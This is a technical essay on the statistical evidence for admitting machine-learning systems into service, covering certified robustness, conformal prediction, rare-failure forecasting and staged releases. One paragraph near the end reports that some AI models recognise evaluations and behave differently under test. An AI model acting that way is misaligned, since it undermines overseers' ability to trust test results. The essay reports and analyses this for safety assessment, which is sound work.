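Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

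To prove this, they worked out which f would make g least stable. Its boundary between classes is flat, perpendicular to the direction in which the image moves, and a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the image by d towards that boundary lowers the winning class's share of the noisy copies to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size.

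Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the engineer estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, she first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. She then classifies 100,000 new copies, counts how many fall in that class, and computes a binomial lower limit on p with error probability α. If the limit is above one half, she uses it as p in the formula for R; otherwise the procedure abstains.

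Suppose all 100,000 copies fall in the same class and α is 0.001. The formula for a clean record gives a lower limit of

> 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8

The certified radius is therefore 3.8σ. It cannot be larger, even if f gives every possible image the same class. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies that all receive the same class, and 5σ about 24 million. Raising σ also raises the limit, but more noise makes the images harder to classify.

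### What a smoothing certificate covers

The image is fixed, and α is the risk of an unlucky draw of noise. The decision-maker can conclude with 99.9% confidence that g's answer is constant within R of this one image. If she certifies 10,000 images this way, an average of up to ten certificates could be wrong.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, objects that even this rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. Lowering α to one in ten million gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are right. When the vote is unanimous, this either shrinks the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ or takes 2.3 times as many samples to keep the same radius.

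The basic computing time is a bigger problem. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 of these images at over 1,500 graphics-card hours.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so the product has to run g, which it can do only by sampling. With 100 noisy copies of an image, Cohen and colleagues' method takes 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the system abstain often, even inside the certified radius, by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

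A stable answer can still be wrong, so researchers measure and report certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. With a sample of that size, the 49% figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

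Later work improved on this by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it. The theorem still applies, because f can be the diffusion model and the classifier together. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe this approach as the state of the art at small radii. They add a second smoothed network that chooses σ for each image. The theorem requires σ to stay constant around the image, so they also certify the choice of σ and use the smaller of the two radii. The table gives their certified accuracies on ImageNet. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image.

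| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report improvements over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the first three radii, but the older classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at all three. That classifier certifies nothing at radius 2, because even a unanimous vote of the 10,000 noisy copies they used certifies a radius of only 3.2σ, or 1.6.

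Small differences between such figures mean little when the test sets are small. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certifies only 100 ImageNet images, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The diffusion model and classifier in the table together have 857 million parameters, about six times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. But the certified changes are small. A radius of 1 covers changes of 8 steps out of 255 to 1,000 pixels. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by one step is a distance of 1.5, so a certificate at radius 1 doesn't cover the ε = 1/255 box that verifiers commonly use.

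Some faster methods weaken the proof. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They run the network once, approximate its response to noise as linear, and draw samples from a distribution based on that approximation. Their confidence limit covers only the error from sampling that distribution, although they say the formal guarantee survives. More samples can't correct an error in the approximation, so without a separate limit on that error the certified radius is an estimate.

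### Conformal prediction

A smoothing certificate covers one image at a time. Conformal prediction applies to a system that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and its guarantee holds on average over future cases.

The tester needs n calibration cases with known answers, none of them used in training. For each case she computes a score that is high when the correct answer fits the system's output badly, such as one minus the probability that the system gave to the correct class. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as her threshold q the score in position

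> k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For each new input, the system returns every class whose score is at most q. The guarantee is that

> P(the returned set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. The proof's only assumption about the system or the data is that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of landing in each of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90.

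The probability is taken over both the calibration set and the new case, but a decision-maker has only one calibration set. If she draws 99 cases independently, her true coverage will vary between sets with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a little under half of sets will give her less than 90%. To claim a particular coverage with 95% confidence, she can test the finished system on fresh cases and compute a binomial lower limit on its coverage.

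The 90% is also an average over different kinds of case. Suppose 90% of a road camera's images come from daytime, when coverage is 97%, and the rest come from night, when it is 27%. Overall coverage is

> 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%

The guarantee holds even though the system's answer leaves out the correct class for nearly three-quarters of the night images. The tester can calibrate separately on night images, but only if she has enough of them and has thought to treat them as a group. If half the images in service are taken at night, the calibration and service data are no longer exchangeable, and coverage drops to 62% even though the system hasn't changed.

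### Controlling other kinds of error

Conformal risk control applies the same idea to any loss that shrinks as the system becomes more cautious. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, set it out as follows. The tester chooses the least cautious setting for which

> (total loss on the calibration cases + largest possible loss on one case) / (n + 1) ≤ α

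The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for approving a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, a limit of 1% with 999 calibration cases allows up to nine wrong approvals among those cases.

A limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, even if none goes wrong. This is about a third of the 3 million clean tests that the binomial formula requires, because the claim is weaker. The limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, with no confidence level for the set she has.

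Zargarbashi and colleagues use risk control to reduce the computation that smoothing needs. They replace the full certificate with a quick check, calibrated to limit how often it approves an image whose class an attacker has changed. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of images and ran the network 2,000 times per image. The quick check approved 56% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the class.

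The 5% limit on wrong approvals was a share of all images, so up to 9% of the approved ones could be wrong. The guarantee covers an attacker who alters images from ordinary traffic in the worst possible way within the radius, but not one who also picks which images to send, because those images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

### Proofs about average accuracy

A proof can also establish average accuracy without sampling. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The transformers' average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

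The most obvious proof runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but is infeasible for longer inputs or a larger vocabulary. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The team proved that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on a few related sequences with at most three distinct numbers.

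Checking only those simpler sequences took about a four-millionth of the arithmetic and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The researchers also tried about a hundred still shorter proofs, which approximate parts of the network. One of the better ones proved at least 70% accuracy, and some proved almost nothing.

The bounds became loose because Gross and colleagues couldn't explain why small errors in different parts of the network don't accumulate. The proof therefore had to assume that the errors combine in the worst way, and in one case the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. That network had a single layer, and Gross and colleagues suspect that errors compounding across layers will be a problem in practice.

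Random testing would give a better figure for these models. A model with 99.92% accuracy would fail on about eight of 10,000 random inputs, from which the tester could claim at least 99.85% accuracy with 95% confidence. The proof adds certainty because it does not depend on a sample, which could be unrepresentative. It also shows which sequences the model gets right, so it provides a hard bound on those. But the average accuracy assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so an operator whose users prefer some inputs would have to recalculate it.

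*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. For now, this is a more realistic use of the proofs than deciding whether to admit a system into service.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers are unlikely to see an output that occurs once in a billion inputs, however bad it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating such probabilities in small transformers. One approach is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a changed distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects the estimate for the change.

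Suppose a failure requires two particular tokens, each of which occurs independently in one input in 1,000. The failure rate is then one in a million. If the tester instead draws each token half the time, a quarter of her samples fail. She weights each failure by (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million, and averaging over all her samples gives the correct rate of one in a million. This was easy because she knew which tokens to look for, whereas with a real network she has to search for them.

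The other approach fits a curve to the network's internal scores on ordinary inputs and estimates the probability of the rare output from the curve's tail. This has the same weakness as the normal curve in Levy and Perl's procedure.

Wu and Hilton gave each method an error score, averaged over eight kinds of input. On two small models, assigning the same probability to every rare output scored 6.5 and 6.9. The best curve-fitting method scored 3.8 and 4.9, and the best importance-sampling method on each model scored 2.2 and 3.2. The better of the two importance-sampling methods varied with the model and the kind of input, so a tester would not know in advance which to trust.

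According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Curve fitting tends to overestimate that probability. The zero estimate is the more dangerous error in an admission decision, because it looks like evidence of safety.

That paper instead breaks the rare event into a series of steps. If a tenth of inputs reach a first score level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on through nine levels, the probability of reaching the last is one in a billion. The tester only has to estimate chances of about one in ten. This should work well if the score rises gradually towards the failure, but it could still miss a failure that comes without warning.

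### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict behaviour at the larger scale from each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They fit a curve to the highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to estimate how bad the worst queries in service will be and how often they will occur.

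Suppose a developer tests 10,000 queries. A hundred of them have an elicitation probability above one in a million, ten are above one in 10,000, and one is above 1%. Each hundredfold increase in the threshold makes queries above it ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, two queries in 100,000 have an elicitation probability above 25%, although none of the test queries had one that high.

The chance of meeting at least one such query follows from a formula in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). If a share s of queries is above the threshold, the chance that n independent queries include at least one is

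> 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at two in 100,000, this comes to 86% for 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues found that their method could predict how often behaviours absent from the evaluation set would occur in a larger set. The method uses a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the worst elicitation probabilities, and so drastically underestimated how often bad queries would occur.

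An extrapolation is weaker than a bound because two curves can nearly match on the test queries but diverge on rarer ones. In the invented example, none of the 10,000 test queries had an elicitation probability above 25%. The binomial formula therefore limits the share of such queries to three in 10,000 with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the tail. The forecast of two in 100,000 is one-fifteenth of that limit, and the whole difference comes from assuming that the pattern continues.

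The forecast may well be closer to the truth, but it can miss failures that the tests give no sign of. If a rare phrase makes the model misbehave every time and no test query comes close to it, the tests contain nothing from which a curve could predict the failure. The binomial limit allows for such a phrase as long as it is rare enough. A good forecast is therefore only weak support for admitting a system, though a bad one is a good reason to refuse it or test it further.

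The table is ordered from hard bounds to measurements. Importance sampling and forecasting come below an ordinary test record because they depend on assumptions that it doesn't need.

| Method | What the probability ranges over | Main assumption | What the decision-maker may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network verifier | No probability involved | The verifier and specification are correct | The property holds for every input in X |
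| Compact proof | Inputs from a stated distribution | Inputs in service follow that distribution | The failure rate is at most p |
| Randomized smoothing | Noise drawn during certification | The product runs the smoothed classifier | The answer is constant within R of this image, with confidence 1 − α |
| Conformal methods | The calibration set and the next case | Calibration and service cases are exchangeable | The expected error is at most α, with no limit for any one group |
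| Test record with a binomial limit | The draw of test inputs | Tests are independent and follow the operational profile | The failure rate is at most p, with confidence 1 − α |
| Importance sampling | Inputs from an altered distribution | The search finds the inputs that matter | The failure rate is roughly p, with no reliable upper limit |
| Extreme-value forecast | The draw of test queries | The fitted tail continues beyond the data | Bad queries will occur at about rate s if the pattern holds |

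## Why measured behaviour may not last, and admission in stages

A test record describes one version of a system, under one mix of conditions, with one way of telling success from failure. If any of these differs in service, the failure rate can exceed the calculated limit, even if the arithmetic was right. Most of these differences can be partly remedied, but none completely, so operators often let a new system into service in stages and keep measuring.

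### When conditions change

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had flown successfully on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put the software's probability of destroying the rocket at 100%. Ariane 4 flights never produced so large a number, so additional successful flights would not have revealed the problem.

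More often, the conditions stay the same but occur in different proportions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an automated car in a city where 14% of driving scenarios are adverse in winter and 9% in summer. Suppose the car fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 others. Its overall failure rate is then about 15 per 100,000 scenarios in winter and 10 in summer, so a summer record would understate the winter rate by a third.

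The remedy is to record the conditions of every test, estimate a failure rate for each condition, and weight the rates by how often each condition is expected in service. *CUBICS* (2026) presents such a method for machine-learning components in vehicles. It needs enough tests in each condition, and it can't account for conditions nobody listed. Language models have the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel, found that their performance declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). A developer who tests mainly in English therefore learns little about the failure rate in Yoruba.

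An old record still has some value after conditions change. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' calculation, an assessor is 80% confident that the car's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be 84.4% confident that the summer rate is at most one in 1,000, assuming the worst prior that fits her beliefs. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little, because her initial beliefs limit how confident it can make her. The old record helps only if she has grounds for thinking the new conditions are no harder than the old ones.

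### When people search for a failure

If a system fails one try in 1,000 and the tries are independent, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and a 95% chance in 3,000. Someone who wants a bad answer keeps trying where an ordinary user might not. Once she finds an input that works, she can pass it on, and it may then become common in service, however rare it was in the tests.

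Limiting the number of tries per person helps a little. Twenty tries give only a 2% chance of a failure, but fifty people with twenty tries each bring the chance back to 63%. A searcher who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer tries than the formula implies.

Developers can try to forecast the danger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues tested the extrapolation method from the previous section on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to predict the highest chance of a harmful answer among 90,000, and the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, the method's predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve. However, the simulated searchers did not adapt to the model's answers, so the forecasts could underestimate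 the risk from people who do.

If a single successful attack would be a disaster, the decision-maker needs to know how the system would behave on the worst input a determined person could find. A random sample of ordinary inputs provides little evidence about that, so the average failure rate is the wrong quantity to limit.

### Tuning, scoring and repeated evidence

A test can also mislead if a developer tries it on many versions of a system and submits only the best. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 10%, and the test has 200 items. At 95% confidence, the exact binomial limit allows at most 12 failures. A version with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would pass by luck 3.2% of the time. If the developer tests twenty such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 48%.

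The developer in this example need not have cheated. She picked a version using the same test that the decision-maker uses for admission, so she selected partly for luck. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version once, on items the developer has never seen. Alternatively, the tester can divide the 5% error probability by the number of versions tried, which here lowers the permitted failures from 12 to 8. But the tester must then know how many versions the developer tried, and after months of adjusting a model against the same test, she may not know herself.

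Scoring is another source of error, particularly when the system's own action changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and the outcome is safe, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted. That reconstruction depends on a model and can be wrong.

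Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions in which the monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed a danger twice. With two misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about one in 7,900 decisions. A less detailed log would show only four failures of unknown type. Counting all four as misses, to be safe, gives a limit of one in 5,500. But Salako and Muhammad found that even attempts to use coarse records conservatively can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Operators should therefore record the type of each failure and keep the inputs, so that someone else can check the judgement later.

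The number of decisions can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. If the monitor decides ten times a second, 50,000 decisions cover only 83 minutes of driving. Successive decisions share the same road, weather and surrounding cars, much like test items that reword a single scenario. Salako and Muhammad call independence approximate at best. Counting separate encounters or journeys gives a smaller but more accurate measure of the evidence.

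### Updates, and models that recognise a test

A test record describes only the version that was tested. Engineers often try to apply it to a new version by arguing that the new version is no worse than the old. Bishop and colleagues point out that if this is true, treating the old record as the new version's own errs only on the side of caution. The claim that the new version is no worse is fairly convincing for a small repair to one part of a conventional program. But retraining can change every weight in a learned system, so an improvement on one kind of input may come with a new failure on another.

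The developer can repeat the tests for each version, but internal tests miss some problems. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) write from experience at Netflix that some slowdowns appear only under real workloads. They consider it difficult and perhaps impossible to build a test environment that fully reproduces live service.

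Some AI models can also now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and alter their behaviour accordingly, as the International AI Safety Report panel warned in its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), carried by AAP. Test results for such a model support a limit on its failures in tests, but more tests of the same kind do not extend that limit to service. More realistic tests and evidence from ordinary use both reduce the problem, but collecting evidence from ordinary use means letting the model into service on some scale before it is known whether the limit holds there.

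### Sizing a release to the evidence

Three thousand tests without a failure support an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 uses. If the system then gets a million uses a day, the tests can't rule out 1,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far smaller. At 1,000 uses a day, they can't rule out one failure a day. Gathering more evidence takes time, but the decision-maker can control how many people depend on the system in the meantime.

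After n observations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the next m uses should produce at most about 3m/n failures. If the decision-maker will accept one expected failure at each stage, she can set m to a third of n. Starting from 3,000 clean tests, she allows 1,000 uses on the first day, 1,333 on the second, and so on. If nothing goes wrong, use reaches a million a day on about day 25, after about 3 million clean observations.

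Few systems would complete that schedule, since even one that fails once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of finishing it without a failure. A practical plan therefore has to allow for some failures and should specify in advance how many will stop the release.

In shadow operation, the system receives real inputs and the operator records its outputs without acting on them, so nobody is exposed to its errors. The test uses the actual operational profile instead of the tester's guess. Scoring is also easier because the system's outputs don't alter what happens next. For the same reason, however, a car in shadow operation never has to recover from its own steering errors, and a chat model receives only the follow-up questions that people asked after reading another model's answers.

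The next stage is a small release, which software companies call a canary test. In the version that Lindon and colleagues describe, the operator picks a small share of users at random and assigns each to either the new version or a copy of the old one. Because assignment is random, a lasting difference between the groups must come from the software. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how a streaming company halts the release and restores the previous version if, for example, errors increase.

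*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) reports that a company divided devices equally between an existing program and its proposed replacement, then counted how often each ran out of memory. The analysis detected an increase in these failures on devices with the new version almost immediately. But this kind of fault can take longer to appear, because a program that slowly uses up memory may run normally for some time before it fails.

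If the small release goes well, the operator widens it under a rule for when to withdraw the system. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 uses, the stage lasts 10,000 uses, and the rule withdraws the system at the fourth failure. A system that just meets the requirement would have a 1.9% chance of being withdrawn by mistake. One that fails ten times as often would have only a 1% chance of staying in service through the stage, and would reach its fourth failure after 4,000 uses on average. The operator should fix the rule before the stage begins, because after three failures they will be tempted to find reasons not to count one of them.

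Even a successful small release has its own operational profile. Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where the future fleet will drive, so the wider stages need to add new places and kinds of user as well as more uses.

### Checking the results every day

An operator running a small release wants to look at the results constantly so she can stop a bad version early. She can't do this with an ordinary statistical test, because its stated error rate holds only for a single look. If she applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first alarm, her overall chance of a false alarm is 14%, and with twenty looks it is 25%. Lindon and colleagues found that developers at Netflix were repeatedly applying tests meant to be applied only once, which is why the company turned to sequential tests.

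A test that stays valid at every look can use a running score. Suppose half the devices have the new version and half the old, and errors are rare. If the two versions are equally reliable, each error is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version fails twice as often, two-thirds of the errors should come from it. The score starts at 1 and changes with each error:

> error in the new version: multiply by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3
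>
> error in the old version: multiply by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

When the versions are equally reliable, the two multipliers average to 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check it after every error, for as long as she likes, and withdraw the new version if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

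Eleven errors in a row from the new version would be enough to withdraw it. On average, withdrawal takes about 55 errors if the new version fails twice as often as the old, and about 14 if it fails ten times as often, so larger problems are detected sooner. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops more general tests for counts of errors.

Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions, because an average can hide the users who suffer most. A new version might leave the average delay before a video starts unchanged while making the longest delays longer. But comparing whole distributions requires a lot of data. With 10,000 devices in each group, their formula for a single look gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points around each curve, which is too wide to reveal a fault that affects one viewer in 1,000. The margins for repeated looks are wider.

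The 5% in these tests is the risk of withdrawing a version that is no worse than the old one, which is a false refusal. It does not limit the risk of false admissions. Comparing each version with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. If each release fails 5% more often than the last and the tests don't detect the increase, the failure rate after twenty releases is 2.65 times the original.

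To limit false admissions, the operator has to assume the new version is unacceptable and look for evidence against that. She can do this with Wald's ratio by admitting the version only when the ratio falls to 1/20. If the unacceptable rate is one failure in 1,000 uses and the good rate is one in 10,000, the ratio reaches 1/20 after 3,327 uses without a failure. A version that fails once in 1,000 uses has at most a 5% chance of ever being admitted, so the operator can check daily here too.

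### How far past safe operation extends

For the strictest requirements, no feasible amount of early operation can support a claim about the system's whole life. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than one death in 100 million miles would still need 69 million fatality-free miles. Bishop and colleagues, who report both figures, therefore ask how long it is reasonable to trust the system on the evidence so far.

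Bishop and colleagues use the method of Strigini and Povyakalo, in which the assessor states only a probability P that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. If the fleet has completed an amount of operation T without a mishap, she can trust it for a further kT, where k depends on P and the confidence she wants. They call kT the confidence horizon.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time t since the first one. The horizon h in calendar time then satisfies

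> (t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

With k = 5, a year of safe operation gives a fleet of constant size a horizon of five years, but gives a steadily growing fleet a horizon of only about a year and five months. The table gives the values of P that Bishop and colleagues calculate for 95% confidence that no mishap will occur.

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | Calendar horizon of a steadily growing fleet after one year | P needed |
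|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 years | 95% |
| 10 | 2.32 years | 93% |
| 5 | 1.45 years | 92% |
| 1 | 0.41 years | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 years | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 years | 7.1% |

Past operation is most useful in the middle of the table, where it turns moderate initial confidence into high confidence for a limited time. Over a very long horizon, the confidence required beforehand is again almost as high as the confidence reached afterwards.

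Bishop and colleagues give an example of specialised vehicles in a controlled environment, such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, giving 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, the horizon is five times that, 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the five vehicles. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A manufacturer could use this calculation to choose a production rate that leaves time to react.

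For ordinary cars, Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable only for a short early period. Their example begins with 80% confidence that the accident rate is very low and requires 90% confidence that each step will pass without a mishap, which gives k = 3. One car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 vehicle-months without a mishap, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. The calculation treats a very low accident rate as zero, which is reasonable over so few kilometres.

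The method assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. It also reduces P to zero after a single mishap, which is sensible during the first few thousand kilometres but too severe later. Even an acceptable system that fails on average once in a million demands has a 10% chance of a failure in the first 100,000 demands and a 50% chance by about 700,000.

Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify a high P for the complex, learned driving functions of an ordinary car. They think such a justification is more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, for example a monitor that brakes when the vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle too fast.

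### When each failure leads to a repair

If the developer finds and removes the fault behind each failure, there is a limit on the total number of failures, however large the fleet becomes. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that a program has N dangerous faults and that each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p. A fault then causes 1/p failures on average before it disappears, so

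> expected failures over the fleet's life ≤ N/p

This assumes that the fleet stops operating while engineers attempt each repair. The limit doesn't depend on how often the faults cause failures, so it holds even if the estimated failure rate is wrong, provided that N includes faults in the specification.

Bishop's aircraft example assumes one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of a successful repair after each failure, and one accident per 1,000 failures. This gives an expected ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs, the number of failures depends on how long repairs take. Bishop assumes a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours and sales of ten units a month, each in use 60% of the time. The expected number of failures rises from ten to 13 if repairs take one month, and to 21 if they take three.

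Bishop calculates that with a three-month delay, the average over five years is 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target of one. His figure for total operating hours appears to be twice the 7.9 million or so that his growth formula gives. With the lower figure, the average is 2.7 per billion, still nearly 40 times lower than without repairs.

The argument depends heavily on the system having a small number of separate faults that engineers can remove one at a time. A wrong line of code is such a fault, but a learned system's tendency to misjudge some kind of scene may not be, and retraining to remove it could create others. Bishop and colleagues also say in the 2022 paper that repairs to machine-learning systems might only make the failure rate go up and down. For a chat model, N could be very large, and nobody knows how to determine it.

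### Who bears the early risk

Staged admission exposes fewer people to an unproven system, but it does not make the system safer for the first of them. Bishop accepts that his repair argument has the same limitation, since the average risk is low over the life of the fleet but can be higher at the start. In his aircraft example, a fleet with the assumed failure rate would have the ten expected failures in the first seven months of sales. He also notes that neither safety standards nor certification bodies accepted such arguments when he wrote.

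The early risk can be much higher than the official figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an aircraft whose developers claim a catastrophic failure probability of one in a billion per flight. An assessor who is 99% confident in the claim, and believes that the probability is otherwise at most one in 1,000, gets an upper limit of about one in 100,000 for the next flight. This is ten thousand times the claimed figure. The 1% of doubt again accounts for almost all of it, so improving the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Safe operation reduces the limit only slowly. An assessor with 80% confidence in a claim of one in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free flights before using a limit of one in 10,000.

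Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, rejects admission in stages for public roads. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that expanding operation because earlier testing was free of mishaps exposes road users to undue risk, as does releasing updates in phases. The accompanying slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), add that arguments from "probably perfect" software won't work as people hope. Pedestrians haven't agreed to take part in the test, and those involved in an accident don't benefit from the evidence it provides.

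Koopman proposes that each expansion should depend on the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, rather than on the number of miles driven. This is a stronger basis because a safety case has to address known hazards before anyone is exposed to them. But Bishop and colleagues stress that its claims can also be wrong, and early operation is one way to find the errors. It seems better to require an adequate safety case before the first stage and then use the results of each stage to challenge it.

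It also matters who sets the revocation rule. Koopman (2023) told the US Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that companies have significant incentives to cut corners at the expense of other road users. A company that sets its own rule has the same incentives when the third or fourth failure occurs.

### Irreversible harm and rare catastrophes

Revocation prevents only later failures. If a system has 100,000 uses a day, fails once in every 1,000 uses, and its failures take three days to come to light, 300 failures will have happened before the operator can react. That matters if the failures injure people, but hardly matters if they only make videos start late. Slides by Koopman (2024) cite an American investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, linked to a recall, that covered 956 crashes and 29 deaths. The system may not have caused every crash, but the figures indicate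 how much harm investigators may have to examine before a recall. Revocation is also impossible for some releases, such as published model weights, because the developer can't take back the copies.

The size and length of a stage should depend on how often a failure might happen, how bad it would be, and how long it would take to appear. If harm develops over months, a week without complaints is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

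Staging is weakest against a catastrophe that is rare and gives no warning. Suppose a system causes one catastrophe in 10 million uses. A small release of 10,000 uses a day for 30 days has only a 3% chance of causing one, so it would almost certainly succeed. Moving to full release on the basis of that result would be a mistake, because at a million uses a day the catastrophe would happen about once every ten days.

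Near misses can give early warning of a catastrophe if it has milder forerunners. A control fault that will eventually crash an aircraft may first cause incidents from which pilots recover. These incidents are more frequent than crashes, so monitoring can reveal the fault earlier. But Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment of a critical system can be, even when procedures are thorough. Some failures may have no milder form, and a person who wants a dangerous answer from a chat model has no reason to report getting one.

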